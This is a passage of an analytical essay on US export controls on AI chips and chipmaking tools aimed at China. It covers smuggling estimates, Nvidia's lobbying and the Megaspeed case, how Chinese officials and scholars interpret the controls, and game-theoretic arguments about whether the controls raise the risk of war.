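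CoCom may still have slowed the Soviet Union down. Maurice Mountain, who directed export controls at the US Defense Department, estimated in 1978 that they had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. Mountain was judging his own programme, and the CIA soon found that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits. The Soviet economy was also bad at absorbing the technology it obtained, which *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes as perhaps the most important reason for the gap. Nobody has been able to separate the effect of that weakness from the effect of the controls.

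Like the Soviet Union, China is a rival superpower that is behind in a technology with military uses, and Washington again needs help from allies to keep it behind. Most other conditions are less favorable to controls this time. China trades heavily with American allies, who see it as a more diffuse threat than the Soviet Union was. Its companies are also good at absorbing foreign technology, so each leak is likely to help China more than it would have helped the Soviet Union.

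CoCom gave its members a regular forum for agreeing on a target, which today's coalition lacks. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has 42 participating countries, including Russia, and leaves every licensing decision to its members. Washington therefore has to negotiate with the Netherlands and Japan separately. But CoCom had to police many goods that companies in several countries could make, and no Soviet buyer faced a monopoly quite like ASML's. *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes chipmaking as close to the ideal case for such controls but predicts that they will weaken over time.

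### Smuggled and rented chips

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. A gigawatt measures the electricity the chips draw, not their computing power. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, and a B200 draws about 2 kilowatts. So 1.5 gigawatts could run about 1.1 million H100s, or 750,000 B200s with as much computing power as 1.7 million H100s. Huawei's entire expected output for 2026 is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s.

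Public trade statistics provide some of the evidence. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports exporting to China. The figures differ because Taiwan records where a server goes first, while China records where it was made, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figures. Many of these servers are ordinary machines that need no licence. But the ones arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which is far too much for an ordinary server.

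Nanos and colleagues estimate the trade visible in these statistics at about $11 billion or more in 2026. That would buy 27,500 servers at $400,000 each. If each server held eight B200s, they would add 220,000 chips, with about as much computing power as 500,000 H100s. But they would draw only about 0.44 gigawatts, so most of the 1.5-gigawatt estimate must rest on earlier years or on SemiAnalysis's private data, which it sells to subscribers. Some of the servers may also contain chips that Nvidia sold with a licence. The exact total is therefore doubtful, but the estimate would have to be very wrong for the smuggling to be trivial compared with Huawei's output.

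These figures leave out the chips that Chinese companies rented in Southeast Asia before the remote-access rule of November 2026. Bloomfield and Gordon write in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them* (2026) that renting gave leading Chinese AI companies access to billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips.

Rented chips are easier to cut off than smuggled ones, because a data-centre operator has a known location and needs new supplies. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. They also point out that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, which an export rule would not obviously prevent.

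### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented Nvidia chips to Chinese technology firms, is under investigation for possible violations of American export controls.

Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), he accepted that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. He said the problem arose further down the supply chain, after Nvidia had sold the chips to computer makers, and that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. He added that Nvidia was still investigating companies linked to Megaspeed, including some it had learned about from recent news reports.

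Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of repeatedly lying to justify sales to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The same day, a Justice Department official told *Newsweek* that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

Much depends on what Nvidia knew, and export law defines knowledge broadly, so a government warning to the company could matter a good deal. Gioino (2026) reports in *'Troubling and potentially telling'* that a Republican senator has demanded Commerce Department letters that would show what officials told Nvidia.

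The hearing also showed how much BIS depends on the companies it regulates. Huang told senators that it was hard to know who ultimately used chips passed through intermediaries, because those users were not Nvidia's customers. Nvidia and other companies had earlier said that chip-tracking technology was untested and might not be feasible. But three days before the hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking software. The Chip Security Act, one of the two chip bills attached to the defence bill, would require location tracking or stock monitoring for exported AI chips.

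### Why companies resist, and when they stop

Chen and Evers expect the leading state's own companies to be a weak point. High-value businesses there tend to oppose economic weapons because they lose sales as a result. Low-value businesses in the rising state tend to cooperate with their government because they gain from the conflict.

Nvidia's conduct fitted this until late 2026. It designed three chips to fall just outside American controls and lobbied hard to keep its Chinese market. In 2025 it campaigned, with White House support, against the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones. The bill's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, says Nvidia spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it. Congress left the act out of that year's defence bill. Bloomfield and Gordon attribute Trump's reversal on chip sales to months of pressure from Huang.

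Bloomfield and Gordon explain why companies have more influence now than under CoCom. In 1960 the US government paid for 65 per cent of the country's research and development, and for the first four years of semiconductor production NASA and the Defense Department were the only buyers. Few technology companies wanted to anger such a customer. By 2024 the government's share of research spending had fallen to 19 per cent. Chinese orders made up more than 20 per cent of sales at Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm in 2022. Bloomfield and Gordon cite Federal Reserve research that found chip controls had cut the market value of American companies by more than $150 billion.

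Yet the companies' lobbying has been failing since the Megaspeed scandal. In September, Mills's *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (2026) reported that both companies were lobbying the administration to soften the defence bill. Two months later, the House speaker spoke of a growing consensus for limits on chip exports, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). The other chip bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would impose a ban of at least 18 months on selling China chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. Nvidia still made $2.4 billion from sales of less advanced chips in China in the three months to October, but it has now stopped selling the H200 there. A scandal could outweigh years of lobbying within weeks, so Chen and Evers's mechanism explains the pressure on the government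 better than it explains the result.

High-value companies also disagree with one another. Amazon and Microsoft reportedly supported the GAIN AI Act because it would have given them priority over Chinese developers in buying scarce chips. Chinese companies are divided too. Huawei and the memory maker CXMT gain from the controls and cooperate with Beijing, as the mechanism predicts, but Chinese AI developers would rather have Nvidia's chips, despite Beijing's import blocks.

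Bloomfield and Gordon propose reducing the resistance by giving research tax credits to companies that lose sales. They concede that this could look like a handout to some of the world's richest firms. Another objection is that Nvidia already sells everything it can make, so losing China costs it little. They reply that companies plan research years ahead and invest more when they expect a larger market. That seems right for the long term, but it gives Congress little reason to act during a shortage. American tax credits would also do nothing for the Dutch government, which has to answer for ASML's losses.

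Evers goes further, arguing in the Cato Institute's *The Economic War on China Is Self-Defeating* that economic coercion drives away potential allies and speeds up China's rise. The dispute over the MATCH Act supports the point about allies, but the claim that coercion speeds up China's rise is harder to accept while Huawei cannot get enough memory to meet demand.

### How leaks shorten the time gained

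Even leaks that are small by American standards can matter. Nvidia is expected to produce about 26 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026. Adding the equivalent of 500,000 smuggled H100s to China's side would reduce the ratio to about 17. Smuggled chips are worth somewhat less than this comparison suggests, because buyers pay more for them, cannot rely on Nvidia for repairs and may struggle to gather enough in one place for a large training run.

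Leaks also mean that a ban has to last longer to be worthwhile, although they are a sign that it may not last. In the earlier bargaining example, a ban kept China's strength at 0.4 instead of 0.5, and when the ban ended China's strength rose to 0.6 for good. The ban was worth imposing only if it lasted at least seven periods. If smuggling halves the ban's effect, China's strength is 0.45 while the ban lasts. The United States then gains 0.05 in each of those periods instead of 0.1 but still loses 0.1 in every later one, so the ban has to last at least 11 periods.

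Bloomfield and Gordon complain that frequent reversals let China legally stockpile equipment and get advanced chips whenever Washington relaxes the rules, while American companies cannot plan their research around a stable market. A Chinese company that expects the controls to return will also keep investing in substitutes even while it can buy from Nvidia, so a temporary relaxation gives China more compute without restoring much of its dependence on American chips. Washington still has not settled on a direction. A few days after BIS filed the strict remote-access rule, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

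Because the controls are meant to delay China, leaks of machines do more damage than leaks of chips. An AI chip smuggled into China in 2026 will be well behind the best chips by 2030, but an immersion lithography machine installed the same year could still be making chips in the 2040s if someone maintains it. A lasting dispute with the Netherlands could therefore shorten that delay more than Megaspeed did, even if every allegation against the company is true.

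## How does China interpret the controls?

China's response depends partly on what its leaders think the controls are for. If they thought the controls were aimed only at military use, they could try to win relief by proving that chips would stay in civilian hands. If they think the controls are meant to hold China back whatever it does, they gain nothing by offering such proof and have good reason to replace American technology as quickly as they can.

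Nobody outside the Chinese leadership can see its private assessments. Official statements show what the government wants foreign governments and its own public to hear. Chinese scholars discuss American motives in more detail, but they work within political limits and often on state grants. How the government and companies spend their money is better evidence of what they believe, because acting on a belief they did not hold would cost them money, but they may have several reasons for the same spending decision.

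### What officials say

On 6 March 2023, five months after the first chip controls, Xi Jinping accused Western countries led by the United States of "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression of China". He was speaking to delegates at an annual political congress, according to Hong Kong's public broadcaster (RTHK, 2023). *China's Xi Jinping Takes Rare Direct Aim at U.S. in Speech* (Wong, Zhai and Areddy, 2023) called this unusual for a leader who had generally avoided criticising the United States directly in public. His foreign minister, Qin Gang, soon echoed him, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

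Xi's quoted sentence does not mention chips, though the Bangkok Post's *Xi decries US-led 'suppression' of China* set it beside Washington's recent sanctions on Chinese chipmakers. The word "all-round" suggests that Xi saw the controls as one part of a larger campaign. That view is broader than the preventive reading, which concerns only one group of technologies.

Later statements mostly respond to particular American decisions.

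| Date | Occasion | Main accusation | What Beijing asked for or threatened |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | US promises licences for the H20 | Zero-sum thinking, unfair treatment of Huawei's chips | Remove more restrictions |
| December 2025 | US allows H200 sales | None | Mutually beneficial cooperation |
| June 2026 | US closes loopholes in the chip controls | Abuse of export controls | Stop discriminating against China |
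| October 2026 | US civilian agencies must stop using Chinese AI | Suppression of Chinese companies | Use the two countries' AI dialogue |
| November 2026 | Remote-access rule | Economic coercion, breach of the leaders' consensus | Consultation, or countermeasures if the US persists |

Chinese officials consistently accuse Washington of stretching "national security" to suppress Chinese companies. The Commerce Ministry's spokeswoman made a version of this charge in Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026), and the ministry repeated it in People's Daily's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun used much the same language about the remote-access rule on 17 November, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

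Guo also said the rule ran counter to "common understandings" between the two countries. The Commerce Ministry, quoted the same day by Global Times, said the rule departed from the consensus reached by the two presidents. Neither ministry specified which promise Washington had broken, and neither repeated Xi's words about containment and encirclement. Accusing a rival of breaking a deal, rather than of having containment as its whole purpose, implies that there is a deal it can return to.

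The milder wording may reflect the timing more than Beijing's beliefs. *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) notes that the criticism came hours before Trump was due in Shenzhen, where he was expected to meet Xi. As host, Xi had good reason not to accuse Trump of encircling China.

"Economic coercion" is also an odd description of the rule, which is closer to denial because it includes no demand that China could satisfy. Guo may simply have been returning an accusation that American officials often make against China.

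The tone of China's official statements is a poor guide to its policy. When Washington reopened sales of the H20, the Commerce Ministry replied that "suppression and containment lead nowhere". When Washington offered the much stronger H200, Guo said only that China had always favoured cooperation that benefits both sides. Geopolitechs' *To Buy or Not to Buy?*, an analysis of the Chinese debate, described this reply as notably positive, but Beijing kept out most of the chips over the following year.

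### What scholars write

Well before the chip controls of October 2022, Segal (2019) found a widespread consensus among Chinese officials and academics that Washington wanted to slow China's rise in science and technology. The controls therefore mostly confirmed what they already believed.

The closest Chinese counterpart to the preventive reading comes from Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan's Center for American Studies, and Wang Biye, a master's student there. In an article whose title translates as *The "Warfare" Strategy of US Technology Competition with China*, Cai and Wang (2025) argue that a dominant state may start a preventive war to keep its advantage over a rising one. They think Washington is applying the methods of such a war to technology.

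Cai and Wang sort American policies by four strategies taken from military theory. Attrition wears China down through limits on investment and academic exchange, and punishment inflicts pain by closing markets to companies such as Huawei. Denial uses export controls to take away the means to compete, while risk uses technology alliances to threaten China with isolation. They argue that denial now reaches well beyond weapons. They cite Washington's 2024 decision to revoke licences that had let Intel and Qualcomm sell chips to Huawei, after Huawei launched a laptop with an Intel AI processor.

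This is close to Evers's account of a preventive economic war, but it does not independently confirm that account, because Cai and Wang take much of their theory from American scholars. Zhao Minghao, another professor at the same Fudan centre, bases his reading partly on Sullivan's September 2022 speech, as Americans who hold this view do. Chinese scholarship is good evidence of how informed people in China understand the controls, but it adds little about why Washington adopted them.

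Cai and Wang's evidence for a power shift is also selective. They report that China's economy grew from 40 per cent of the size of America's in 2010 to 64 per cent in 2023, but do not mention that the figure was higher in 2021.

In *US Chip Suppression of China from a Geotechnology Perspective*, Zhao (2023) treated the October 2022 rule as a turning point because it covered products, equipment, materials and people together. He also reported that Washington was considering limits on cloud computing for Chinese customers, about three years before BIS issued the remote-access rule. His analysis gave Beijing reason to expect the controls to keep tightening. But he also saw obstacles, including rivalries within the American chip industry, disputes between companies and the government, and disagreements with allies.

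Other scholars give American domestic politics a larger role. Liu Jin (2024), a doctoral student at Nankai University, attributes Biden's technology strategy to both technological change and domestic political and economic agendas. Zhang Xinzhi and Tang Qiaoying (2023) emphasise policymakers' poor information and rent-seeking by companies, which use policy to win money or protection. Zhang is a doctoral student at East China Normal University and Tang an assistant research fellow at the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences. Both articles still describe a policy of cutting technological ties with China, so they use domestic politics to explain how containment works and why it may work badly, not as an alternative motive.

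Chinese scholars differ more over how to respond to the controls than over why Washington imposed them. Qin Yubin, a doctoral student at Fudan, and Jiang Tianjiao, an associate research fellow there, think Washington wants to break the momentum of China's rise, but they still recommend looking for areas of agreement in which the two powers could compete in a healthier way (Qin and Jiang 2023). *U.S. Technology Competition with China and China's Countermeasures*, by two Chinese economists, advises Beijing to stay open to talks with Washington, improve relations with American allies and invest in its own technology. Talking to Washington is worthwhile only if American policy can change, so these scholars do not regard containment as entirely fixed.

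Some Chinese commentators argue that the controls will fail or even help China. *Efforts to isolate China put technology leaps at risk, academic says* (Ke, Meng and Xu-Pan, 2023) quotes Yan Xuetong, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, as saying that American "de-risking" is meant to suppress China's development. But Yan also told China Daily that tariffs had failed to dismantle "Made in China" and that a country's strength depends on its domestic policies. State media go further, with headlines such as "Higher walls, stronger innovation". Cai and Wang, by contrast, describe severe damage to China's advanced manufacturing and note that Huawei fell from second place in world smartphone sales to outside the top five. Beijing also keeps demanding that the controls be removed, which it would have little reason to do if they helped China.

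These writers matter because Chinese leaders still consult academics, policy experts and former officials, whose advice perceptibly affects policy, according to Chatham House (2024). It also finds that domestic politics and long-term economic needs shape Beijing's policy towards the United States more than American containment does. Ordinary people seem to share the scholars' view. ORF's *China's Pushback Against the U.S* (2025) cites a Tsinghua University centre's survey in which about 90 per cent of respondents believed the United States was containing China's development, though that figure partly reflects how well the official message has spread.

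### Self-reliance before and after 2022

China was trying to make its own chips long before the United States restricted AI chips. In 2014 it set up a national investment fund for the industry with about 139 billion yuan. The Made in China 2025 plan, published the following year, set a target of 70 per cent domestic content in core components and materials by 2025. In a July 2022 letter cited by Zhao, the American commerce and defence secretaries told Congress that China had put $150 billion into chips since 2014. All of this came before the first chip controls, so spending on self-reliance cannot by itself show how China interprets them.

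Changes in the programme are more informative. The fund's second round, in 2019, raised about 204 billion yuan, 47 per cent more than the first. Its third, in 2024, raised 344 billion, 69 per cent more than the second. Growth seems to have accelerated after 2022, but three rounds are too few to prove it, and the second round also followed a shock. In April 2018 Washington barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, and ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks. CSIS describes that measure and the 2019 controls on Huawei as a landmark for China's national security community, although self-sufficiency in chips was already a top priority.

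Analysts disagree about how much the October 2022 controls added to China's drive for self-reliance. CSIS's *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* places the turning point in Chinese thinking between 2018 and 2022. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* says the controls "turbocharged" the drive. Sam Bresnick, a research fellow at Georgetown University, argues in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (2026) that Beijing identified chips as a vulnerability over a decade ago and that stricter controls would now do little to strengthen its resolve. Bresnick is writing about the effect of further restrictions, so he and Rhodium could both be right.

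Since 2022 the leadership has also taken more direct control. In 2023 the Communist Party created a Central Science and Technology Commission, which Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang leads. Ding also leads the group that approves chip mergers and directs research money towards "bottleneck technologies", according to CSIS. Huawei is trying to remove American components from its entire supply chain, including the software engineers use to lay out chips.

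The government now also guarantees domestic chipmakers some customers. Bresnick reports that it told data centres to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese producers, and chip factories to buy half of their tools from domestic suppliers. Chinese products are often worse, so these quotas disadvantage buyers in a way that a subsidy would not. The quotas suggest that Beijing expects the pressure to last, though it might also impose them simply to build a strong chip industry.

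### Why refuse chips that Washington will sell?

China's reluctance to buy the chips Washington permits is the most revealing part of its conduct, because its AI companies badly want them. Beijing's resistance began with Nvidia's H20 in July 2025. That month, Washington promised to license the chip, and China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" that could let outsiders monitor or disable it. Wang and Delach report in *Acceleration or Autonomy?* that Nvidia denied wrongdoing, but the *People's Daily* still asked in an August commentary how China could trust the company.

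After Washington announced the H200 sales in December 2025, two Chinese government agencies called in Alibaba and other companies to ask how many of the chips they needed. According to Geopolitechs, officials regarded any purchases as a temporary answer to a shortage and considered tying each company's quota to the number of domestic chips it bought. They planned to tell companies their decision privately instead of announcing it.

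The approvals that followed led to few deliveries. Wang and Delach say that Beijing authorised 400,000 H200s for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance in early 2026, but the companies had not placed orders for them. The US State Department caused some of the delay by pressing for tighter terms. In June Bresnick wrote that the Chinese government had still not approved imports. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first chips arrived in August and that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

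By November about 600,000 H200s were held up in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report. Together they have about two-thirds as much computing power as everything Huawei was expected to make in 2026. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. A server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial market, three times the price a year earlier.

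The Chinese government's choice to leave so much compute in a warehouse during a shortage is the best answer to the objection that Chinese talk of containment is only propaganda. The government would have had little reason to do this if it privately thought American supply was safe. It could still have had other reasons, and the evidence fits some of them better than others.

Many Chinese commentators say they fear another cut-off. Xiang Ligang, a prominent technology commentator, argues that the United States can approve sales today and ban them tomorrow. The H20 is a good example, since Washington halted its export in April 2025 after companies had built systems around it. But this fear does not fully explain the refusal, because a chip keeps working after its supplier stops selling. Buyers who expect a ban usually stockpile, as Chinese companies did with high-bandwidth memory in 2024.

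Distrust of Washington explains more once the calculation includes the loss from rewriting software. Suppose a company gets 0.4 units more value a year from Nvidia's chips than from Huawei's, but would lose 1 unit if a cut-off forced it to rewrite its programs. If the chance of a cut-off is 20 per cent a year, the expected loss is 0.2 units a year, so the company should buy from Nvidia. Now suppose each year of using Huawei's chips also gives Huawei experience worth 0.3 units to China as a whole. For the government, Nvidia's advantage is then only 0.1 units, less than the expected loss, so it should refuse. The government and companies can therefore distrust Washington equally and still disagree about buying Nvidia's chips.

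A desire to protect domestic chipmakers would explain the form of Beijing's restrictions well. AsiaOne cites an earlier report that officials would let companies buy limited numbers of H200s to train models but wanted them to run finished models on Chinese processors. Chinese chips are much closer to Nvidia's at running models than at training them, so Beijing seems to be allowing imports mainly where its own industry cannot compete. It is probably protecting future sales more than current ones. A semiconductor consultant quoted by Geopolitechs estimates that Chinese cloud companies need at least 4 million AI processors. Cambricon, a leading Chinese designer, shipped only 70,000 to 80,000 in 2025.

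Chinese orders for a weaker Nvidia graphics card, the RTX Pro 5500, complicate this explanation. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of the cards, with a combined list price of over $35 billion. Like the H200, the card runs Nvidia's CUDA software, so if Beijing lets these orders in, it cannot be very worried about dependence on CUDA.

Bargaining explains Beijing's restriction less well. An analyst at a chip design company did predict that Beijing's approval would depend on its relations with Washington. American officials had presented the H20 as part of trade talks, so Beijing may also want to avoid treating a chip sale as a favour it must return. But a restriction kept mainly for bargaining should ease when there is something to gain. Most of the H200s were still in Hong Kong less than two weeks before Trump's visit to Shenzhen, when releasing them would have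 been an obvious goodwill gesture.

Distrust and a desire to protect domestic industry together best explain the government's conduct. Buyers seem to feel both less strongly than the government does. A representative of a Chinese cloud company dismissed the fear of lock-in, recalling that China once imported all its computers and later made its own.

### Chips, machines and concessions

Some Chinese scholars regard all the controls as parts of one design. Yang Chao of Beijing Forestry University and Li Wei and He Jun of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences distinguish restrictions on finished chips, on chipmaking equipment and design software, and on rented computing. They conclude that Washington has placed obstacles at every important stage of the industry (Yang, Li and He 2024). They recommend closer ties with countries outside the main chip powers, unconventional kinds of chip, and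 shared research institutes modelled on Belgium's Imec.

Beijing restricts imports of chips more than imports of the machines that make them. It has kept out most of the H200 chips, but Chinese factories still buy foreign machines on a large scale, including ASML's, despite the quota for domestic tools. The difference makes sense if the aim is self-reliance, because imported machines help China make its own chips, while imported chips compete with them.

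The equipment controls are also harder to present to a Chinese audience as only an effort to stay ahead. Gregory Allen of CSIS argued in The Wire China that they were meant to degrade China's existing capacity by cutting off spare parts for machines already in its factories. CSIS's *China's Semiconductor Industry Advances despite U.S. Export Controls* says the situation changed dramatically in October 2022, when Washington restricted equipment and the work of American staff.

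Chinese interpretations vary most when Washington relaxes the controls. The Star's *Does Trump's Nvidia chip flip reveal anxieties on both sides* (2026) reports that many Chinese commentators saw the H200 offer as a Trojan horse, while others thought the American control system was starting to crumble. ThePrint's *China isn't impressed with Trump H200 chip offer* reports that commentators called the offer a "poison pill". Hu Xijin, a well-known Chinese media figure, called it an open strategy to keep Chinese companies dependent and weaken China's motivation to develop its own chips. A commentary in Caixin Global (2025) suggested that Washington wanted to keep China one generation behind while still earning money there. Xiang's simpler explanation was that Nvidia was clearing its stock.

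Chinese suspicion of a trap has some basis in Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted". But the suspicion, like the American argument for selling chips, can be made to fit any decision Washington makes about them.

The belief that the controls are crumbling could affect Chinese policy more. Bresnick thinks China's restrictions on rare earths frightened the Trump administration into its softer approach. If officials in Beijing agree, they will have learned that they can get controls loosened by applying pressure. Some Chinese researchers already want to apply more. In June 2026 a team of scientists proposed export restrictions in 63 technology sectors, aimed at the United States and its allies, according to The Star's *China team drafts 'comprehensive' sanctions list targeting US, allies* (2026).

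## Do the controls make each side's promises harder to believe?

The preventive case for the controls starts from the problem that a rising China cannot convincingly promise to limit its demands once it is strong. The controls may have added to this problem, because Washington now also has to persuade Beijing that it will not use its own lead to keep China down.

The controls could make each side's promises harder to believe in three ways. Beijing may conclude that Washington wants China weak whatever China does. China may come to expect its position to worsen, which would give it a reason to act early. And lost trade leaves both governments with less to lose if they break their promises. Each can happen without the others, so a rule can do harm by changing the balance of power even if Beijing learns nothing new from it about American aims.

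### What Beijing can infer from the controls

In what political scientists call a "security dilemma", one state's efforts to protect itself make another state less safe. The second state then arms or looks for allies, and the first feels less safe than before, although neither wanted a conflict. The problem is worst when defensive and offensive measures look alike. A ban on advanced chips is an extreme case because it affects both civilian and military buyers, and Beijing cannot tell from the rule which of them Washington meant to target.

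American descriptions of the policy have not made US promises easier to believe. Bradford and colleagues write that US officials meant the October 2022 rules to deny China chips for its broader economy as well as for its military and surveillance systems. *Re-Balancing the Strategy of Tech Containment*, a Foreign Policy Research Institute paper that supports the controls, uses the word "containment" in its title. The paper comes from a think tank, not the government, but a Chinese reader might still find it a franker account of US aims than official assurances.

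A statement is weak evidence of a government's aims if any government could make it without losing anything. Costly signals, which are actions that only a government with certain aims would think worth the sacrifice, are better evidence. The controls cost American companies large sales, which is fairly clear evidence that Washington cared a great deal about China's AI. Its reason for caring is less clear, since a government afraid only of Chinese weapons might have accepted the same losses.

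A small calculation illustrates the difference. Suppose Beijing at first thinks Washington is equally likely to want containment or to fear only China's military. It expects a government that wants containment to impose such controls with a probability of 0.9, and one that fears only weapons to do so with a probability of 0.6. After the controls appear, Beijing should put the probability of containment at

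(0.5 × 0.9)/(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6.

That is higher than before but well short of certainty, because either kind of government might have imposed the controls.

The lack of any demand probably did more to convince Beijing, because before 2026 Washington made no practical offer to relax the rules on the most advanced chips in return for proof of civilian use. The lack of a demand also removed an ordinary way for rivals to build trust. When a government attaches a demand to a sanction, the target can comply, and the government can then show that it keeps its word by lifting the sanction. Under pure denial, China cannot earn relief by behaving well, so Washington has no promise of relief to keep.

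Adding a demand now might not achieve much. Drezner (1998), in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, models sanctions between states that expect further disputes, and finds strong statistical support for the model. Governments that expect frequent conflict with a target are more willing to impose sanctions, even expensive ones, but targets with the same expectation concede less, presumably because a concession now would weaken them in the next dispute. The United States and China both expect many more disputes, so Washington is strongly inclined to use chips as leverage but unlikely to get much in return.

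### A closing window for China

The condition for preventive war applies to whichever state expects to lose strength, and if the controls work well enough, that state could be China. Suppose again that a gain in the next period is worth 0.9 of the same gain now and that war costs each side 0.1 per period. The right side of the condition is then 0.19. The United States would prevail in a conflict today with probability 0.55. If China expects that figure to rise to 0.80, the left side is

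0.9 × 0.80 − 0.55 = 0.17,

and peace holds. If China expects it to rise to 0.85, the left side is

0.9 × 0.85 − 0.55 = 0.215,

and peace fails. China can expect 3.5 in total from war in both cases. The most it can expect from peace is 3.7 if the American figure rises to 0.80, but only 3.25 if it rises to 0.85. This is the original commitment problem with the roles reversed, since Washington's promises are now the ones that would not hold. It explains how severe sanctions can provoke a war that moderate ones would prevent.

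The two versions of the problem together limit what controls can safely do. In this example, China's chance of prevailing today is 0.45. The United States would have reason to fight first if that chance were about to rise above roughly 0.71, and China would if it were about to fall below roughly 0.18. Controls make peace safer when they lower China's expected chance from above 0.71 to between those figures, but they become dangerous when they push it below 0.18. Sullivan's aim of keeping the largest possible lead sets no lower limit on China's expected chance.

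The actual numbers are unknown, and the safe range depends heavily on who makes the demands. If the rising state makes them, as in Fearon's version of the model, the range shrinks to about 0.38–0.51.

Controls can also slow China's rise without causing China to decline. Suppose China's chance of prevailing would rise from 0.45 to 0.75 without controls, but only to 0.55 with them. China would lose much of the gain it would have made, but its position would still improve, so it would do better by waiting. The closing-window argument works only if Chinese leaders expect their position to become worse than it is today.

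Chinese AI models have so far stayed within months of American ones, which gives Chinese leaders little reason to expect a sudden decline. The gap in chip production is more alarming for them. If they came to believe that compute would decide who first builds far more capable AI, they could expect a sudden decline even while their models still looked competitive.

### Trade as a reason to keep promises

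Less trade gives each side less to lose from war, which narrows the safe range at both ends. If each side's loss from war were 0.07 instead of 0.1, a rise in American prospects to 0.80, which was safe before, would lead to war. The safe range for China's future strength would shrink from 0.18–0.71 to 0.24–0.65. Advanced chips are a small part of trade between the two countries, so the controls could have an effect that large only if they led to a much wider economic separation.

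The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that whether states go to war depends more on the trade their leaders expect in future than on the trade they have now. Liberal scholars usually hold that trade makes war too expensive, while realists point out that it leaves states dependent on possible enemies. Copeland thinks each is right under different expectations. Leaders who expect trade to continue will accept dependence because trade makes their country richer and eventually stronger, but those who expect a cut-off may seize what they need while they still can. Snyder (2015) notes in *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict* that the theory also depends on whether a state thinks interdependence will benefit it or make it vulnerable.

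Copeland (2022), in *When Trade Leads to War*, applied the theory to Taiwan about six weeks before BIS released the first chip controls. China then depended on Taiwan for more than 90 per cent of its high-tech chips. Copeland warned that if Beijing suspected Washington would cut off this supply, it might take the island before China's economy declined. A prominent Chinese economist had recommended something similar that June if China faced sanctions like those on Russia. Copeland advised Washington to assure Beijing that it would keep receiving Taiwanese chips, even if it could not have the machines to make them. BIS soon restricted both the machines and the most advanced chips.

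The historical evidence for the theory comes mainly from Copeland's 2015 book, which examines 40 cases of crisis and war among major powers between 1790 and 1991 and reports that 86.7 per cent support the theory. In a sharply critical review in McAllister, Fordham and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (2016), Benjamin Fordham objects that Copeland studied only crises, wars and the periods leading up to them, and so left out major powers that traded and stayed at peace, such as Britain and the United States after 1896. Copeland also deals with some cases in only a few sentences.

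Fordham's objection matters a good deal for chips. At best, the 86.7 per cent shows how often fears about trade accompanied conflicts that occurred. Judging the danger of the chip controls requires knowing how often a cut-off leads to war, which a sample of conflicts cannot show.

Copeland has become less worried. Interviewed for Bloomberg's *How a Trade War With China Could Become a Hot War* (2025), he supported continued restrictions on the most advanced technology and thought a Chinese attack on Taiwan very unlikely. He cited an estimate that the sanctions following an attack would shrink China's economy by about 17 per cent. On this view, China still expects to trade with most of the world and would lose that trade by attacking. The cut-off he feared in 2022 has partly happened, and China has not gone to war over it.

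He also expects governments that are unsure about future trade to hedge by waiting and finding other partners. That describes Beijing's conduct since 2025 fairly well, since it has supported its own chipmakers and continued to trade.

### The oil embargo of 1941

People who fear that the controls could lead to war most often compare them with the American oil embargo on Japan. Monteiro and Debs (2018) recount the crisis in *An Economic Theory of War*. Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in June 1941 removed a threat to Japan's north. On 2 July the Japanese government decided to expand into Southeast Asia to get oil and other resources, and on 24 July it began the advance. Washington immediately froze Japanese assets, which soon ended oil shipments. Months of negotiation failed, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December.

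The embargo was one of several causes. Japan's leaders had accepted the risk of war with Britain and the United States when they approved the southern advance in July, before they lost the oil. Fordham adds that a series of assassinations had helped produce an uncompromising group of leaders in Tokyo, and that other leaders might have chosen differently.

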